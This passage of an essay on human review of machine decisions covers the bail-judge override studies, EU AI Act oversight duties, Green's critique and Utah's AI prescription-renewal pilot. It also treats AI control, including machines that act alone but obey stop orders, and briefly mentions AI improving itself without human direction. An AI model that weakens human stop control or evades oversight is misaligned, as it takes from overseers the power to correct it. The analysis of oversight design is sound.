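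| Acts without asking but obeys orders to stop | 9.70 | 3.93 |

With these invented figures, a machine that obeys orders to stop loses almost nothing when it is right, and when it is wrong, obeying recovers more than half of what asking first would add. As with coding agents, this works only if someone is watching and can step in before the damage is done, so asking first is still safer for irreversible actions, even though it loses the 0.3.

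People could relax the rule for a particular machine, but they would need evidence other than its confidence. With this human, acting alone is better only if fewer than about 2.6% of the machine's proposed actions are bad. To be 95% confident of that, people would need to see it propose about 116 actions in a row without a bad one. They would also have to judge those actions more accurately than the quick answers, which are wrong 5% of the time. The result would apply only to the kinds of action tested.

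## Rules that require a human reviewer: bail, the EU AI Act and Utah prescriptions

A government can set rules for when a human must review a machine's decision, instead of leaving that choice to the machine or its developer. In many American bail hearings, a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but always makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. Utah has let an AI system handle prescription renewals, with doctors checking every one at first and fewer later. Such rules improve decisions only if the reviewer can tell when the machine is wrong, and the bail courts have the best records for testing that.

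### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

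An algorithm scored both risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended release in 84% of cases. The judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge may want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did and accept more misconduct in return. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they worked out what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Since the release rate is the same in both cases, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants the judge released.

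### Estimating what detained people would have done

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. Someone in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Simple bounds put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0%, if those people would all have offended, to 98%, if they would all have behaved well.

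To narrow this range, the researchers used the court's rotating shifts. Defendants arrested at the same time and place got a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance, so the judges saw similar people. If a judge released everyone whose risk score fell below some cutoff, the group's true misconduct rate would be known, because nobody's behavior would be missing. Many judges come close to doing this for low-risk groups. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants in the group against the share released, then drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%. They repeated this for other cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

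In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

If the court had released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants might have been lower, at an estimated 14.7% instead of 15.9%. Total misconduct would probably still have been higher, because more people would have been free to commit it. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the difference may be due to chance, and the 69% is uncertain by many points too. The 90% is more certain. It was still at least 87% when the researchers extended their lines only as far as the most lenient judge, and it was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

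These results are about quick reviews. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything, so the study can't show how well a judge would do after a proper interview.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues also divided the judges into a larger group that very probably did worse than the algorithm and a smaller group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but experience, political party, race, gender and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in.

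Both groups used the algorithm's inputs, such as past arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges detained more people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They also released more people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, although these factors do predict misconduct.

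The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' advantage. They were 13 points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from choosing the right conditions for each defendant.

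A court could let only the better judges override the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm, the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the better group lowered it by 1.5. The average was a rise of 2.4 points, which implies that the better group handled about 22% of the cases. If the other judges had followed the algorithm, misconduct would have been about 0.3 points lower than under the algorithm alone. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers sorted the judges using the same results, and some of the better judges were probably lucky. Luck doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since a judge who did 1 point worse than another in the first half of the period tended to do about 0.7 points worse in the second.

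It takes a long time to find out which group a particular judge belongs to. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in more than three years. With a misconduct rate of about 16%, chance alone can move a judge's rate by 3 points either way, which is more than the average difference between the judges and the algorithm. The court also can't check individual decisions to detain someone against the algorithm's advice, because the detained person had no chance to prove the judge wrong.

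To find out whether a judge's second opinion is worth having, a court should therefore look at what happened when the judge disagreed with the algorithm, and at what the judge knew that the algorithm didn't. In this city, a judge's seniority would not have helped the court decide. Until a court has enough cases, it can at least ask judges to give a reason for each override, and discount reasons like a missing telephone number.

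### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be stronger where the risk or the system's autonomy is greater. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

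Little in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human to look at any particular case. Under that article, an employer could let a system sort thousands of job applications a day while a trained person monitors it and steps in when something seems wrong.

Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The bail judges mostly relied on the algorithm too little. They had the power to override it, knew its inputs and had training in its scoring system, but most of them still made its results worse. Article 14 guarantees the power to override but doesn't require evidence that overrides help.

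The exception to this approach is remote biometric identification, in which a system matches, say, a face on camera to a name in a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match could therefore lead to an arrest without a second person having checked it.

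Both people must agree here, whereas in breast screening either radiologist can flag an image, so the second person prevents some false matches but also rejects some true ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, together they confirm 1% of false matches and 81% of true ones. If the false matches that the first reviewer confirms are all lookalikes close enough to fool anyone, the second reviewer will confirm them too. Two people looking at the same pair of photographs have almost the same information, so the second reviewer probably prevents far fewer false matches than if their errors were independent.

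None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for many systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 14 and 26. The 2027 date applies to uses such as biometrics, employment and border control. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

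### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer.

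An invented example shows how the second flaw could make people worse off. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 10% of applicants, and an agency won't use any system with an error rate above 5%. The agency adopts the algorithm because it assumes that human reviewers will catch 60% of the errors, leaving a rate of 4%. If they catch only 15%, the rate is 8.5%, and the agency is using a system it would have rejected without the promise of review. But if the agency would have adopted the algorithm anyway, even weak review helps, by lowering the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. Green's objection is therefore strongest where human review persuades an agency or a legislature to accept an algorithm, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

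Immigration detention provides some evidence for the first flaw. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American immigration officers whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode it only slightly more often after that, even though it recommended detention much more often. Their supervisors then became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release someone.

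The immigration officers followed their tool too readily, while most of the bail judges departed from theirs too readily. A general instruction to trust machines less would have helped the officers but made the judges' decisions worse. Workload may also contribute to the problem. Hindi reports in *Green* (2025) that Green has observed that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

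Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. Utah's prescription program meets part of this standard because it tests the machine before reducing human review.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a trial. It did so for Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides had signed the agreement by late October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

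A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problems, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can renew more than 170 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but it can't renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

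Human review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Early news reports differed from the signed agreement, which counts the first 250 patients in total. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeated a similar figure from Politico. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a separate count for each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250.

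The main evidence Doctronic offered was a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewing a drug someone has taken for years, where the danger may be a slow change the patient hasn't noticed. Agreement with a clinician doesn't prove that the AI was right, because both can miss the same thing.

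### Results and objections

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctors had disagreed with the AI in some cases, but Doctronic rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about features such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

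Medical Economics' *Utah's AI prescription pilot survives pushback* (2026) reports that the AI was passing 28% of cases to human clinicians by May. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. So after six months, either the service had reached fewer than 250 patients or the state was requiring more review than the minimum in the signed agreement.

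In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board argued that each refill is a clinical decision and a chance to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction. Patients who keep renewing without that decision, it said, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused, mainly on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and the program therefore already met the standard of care (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good defense of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when most renewals will go out without a doctor's review.

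Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI should be compared with the hurried approvals patients get now, and its questions may be more thorough. The board, by contrast, describes what a renewal should be. Neither side cites figures on how often doctors catch a problem when they renew a prescription, which would help settle the dispute.

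The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. Without them, a reviewing Doctronic doctor may see little beyond what the AI collected. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and the reviewer will both miss it, and their agreement will count in the AI's favor. The patient's own doctor would give a more informative second opinion, but more slowly.

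It is also unclear who should regulate such a system. States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical technology. Some experts think Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What an error-free run can show

Suppose the first phase had produced 250 renewals and no errors. An AI that makes an error in 1.2% of renewals would still have a 5% chance of such a run, so by the usual 95% standard, the run rules out only error rates above 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit. The table assumes that a doctor needs two minutes for each review.

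| Renewals without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate | Doctors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,190 | 8 hours |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 | 42 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 hours |

The study of urgent-care visits doesn't improve much on this. The AI's treatment plan differed from the clinician's in 4 of 500 cases, or 0.8%. An AI that made errors at that rate would have about a 13% chance of completing 250 renewals without an error.

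Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how harmful the errors are. Renewing an allergy pill for someone who no longer needs it does little harm, but renewing a blood thinner for someone with a new bleeding problem could be fatal. If 3% of patients take blood thinners, the first 250 renewals would include about 8 for those drugs, and finding no errors in those 8 would rule out only error rates above 31%. This is the best argument for the terms in the news reports, because reviewing 250 renewals in each class would lower the limit for blood thinners to 1.2%.

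All these figures assume that the reviewing doctor notices every error. If doctors notice only half, finding no errors in 250 renewals rules out only error rates above 2.4%. If they approve by habit and catch as few errors as the testers of coding agents did, an AI that made mistakes in nearly 9% of renewals could pass. Utah could measure how often doctors notice errors by adding a few renewals with known errors to the real ones and counting how many the doctors stop before they reach a pharmacy.

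A longer first phase would be worth the doctors' time. At two minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take about 100 hours, spread over months, and could rule out error rates above 1 in 1,000 if the doctors were attentive. But the result would apply only to the version of the AI they tested and to patients like those who had used it. Doctronic plans regular updates, and people who sign up early may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

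Sampling in the third phase is a weak safeguard for any one patient. If doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals, they never see at least nine in ten errors, and they see the rest only after the prescription has gone out. They would also be slow to notice that the AI had got worse, as they would be if they reread only a sample of low-risk mammograms. They would learn more from the same hours if they reviewed more renewals for dangerous drugs and fewer for vitamins.

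### Reasons for review other than accuracy

People who accept Green's evidence about weak oversight can still want a person involved, most often for accountability. A patient or defendant should be able to hold someone responsible for a decision. But making reviewers accountable doesn't always make them better at reviewing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

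An algorithm can also weaken accountability by giving the reviewer an excuse. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations to judges. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges may follow such advice partly because it protects them from blame if the defendant reoffends.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic makes the company fully responsible for running the system, and anyone the system harms can still sue. A doctor's name appears on each renewal, but the state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for lending their names to the AI's decisions. The name alone gives the patient little protection, because the doctor may never have seen the case. The company's liability gives it a reason to prevent errors whether or not anyone reviews each renewal. So accountability is a good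 reason to make someone answerable for the system, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every decision.

The right to contest a decision is a stronger reason for keeping human reviewers. European data protection law gives people this right, and the right to have a human intervene, for many fully automated decisions with serious effects. The person affected often has information the system lacked, so an appeal can bring in that information as well as a new reviewer.

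Appeals also direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and 30% of the people affected by those errors appeal, compared with 3% of everyone else. Reviewers would look at only 3.5% of all cases, and about 17% of those would contain an error. But people appeal only if they think they have been wronged. A patient will notice if the AI refuses a renewal, but a patient who gets a dangerous renewal has received what they asked for and has no reason to complain. In Utah, the right to request a doctor is therefore a better check on mistaken refusals than on mistaken approvals, which are more dangerous.

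A third reply to Green is that people need practice. If doctors stop deciding renewals, fewer of them will be able to judge whether the AI is deciding well, or to take over if it fails. This is a reason to keep some human decisions even after the machine is more accurate, but doctors get little practice from reading the AI's answer and approving it. It would be better to give them a random sample of cases to decide before they see the AI's answer. This would keep up their skills and produce independent opinions, which the state could use to measure the AI's errors.

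Some people want humans to stay in charge however accurate the machine becomes. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also warned that AI could soon reach a "dangerous tipping point" where it improves itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). His position, like a fixed rule of deferring in the off-switch game, has no accuracy threshold at which human control could end. Even after 30,000 perfect renewals, people would still need to be able to stop the system.

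Control in this sense doesn't require a second opinion on every case. Utah's officials can end the agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, so they would keep control of the program even if doctors stopped reviewing renewals. But to use that power well, they would have to know when something had gone wrong, so they would still need people to check some of the AI's decisions.
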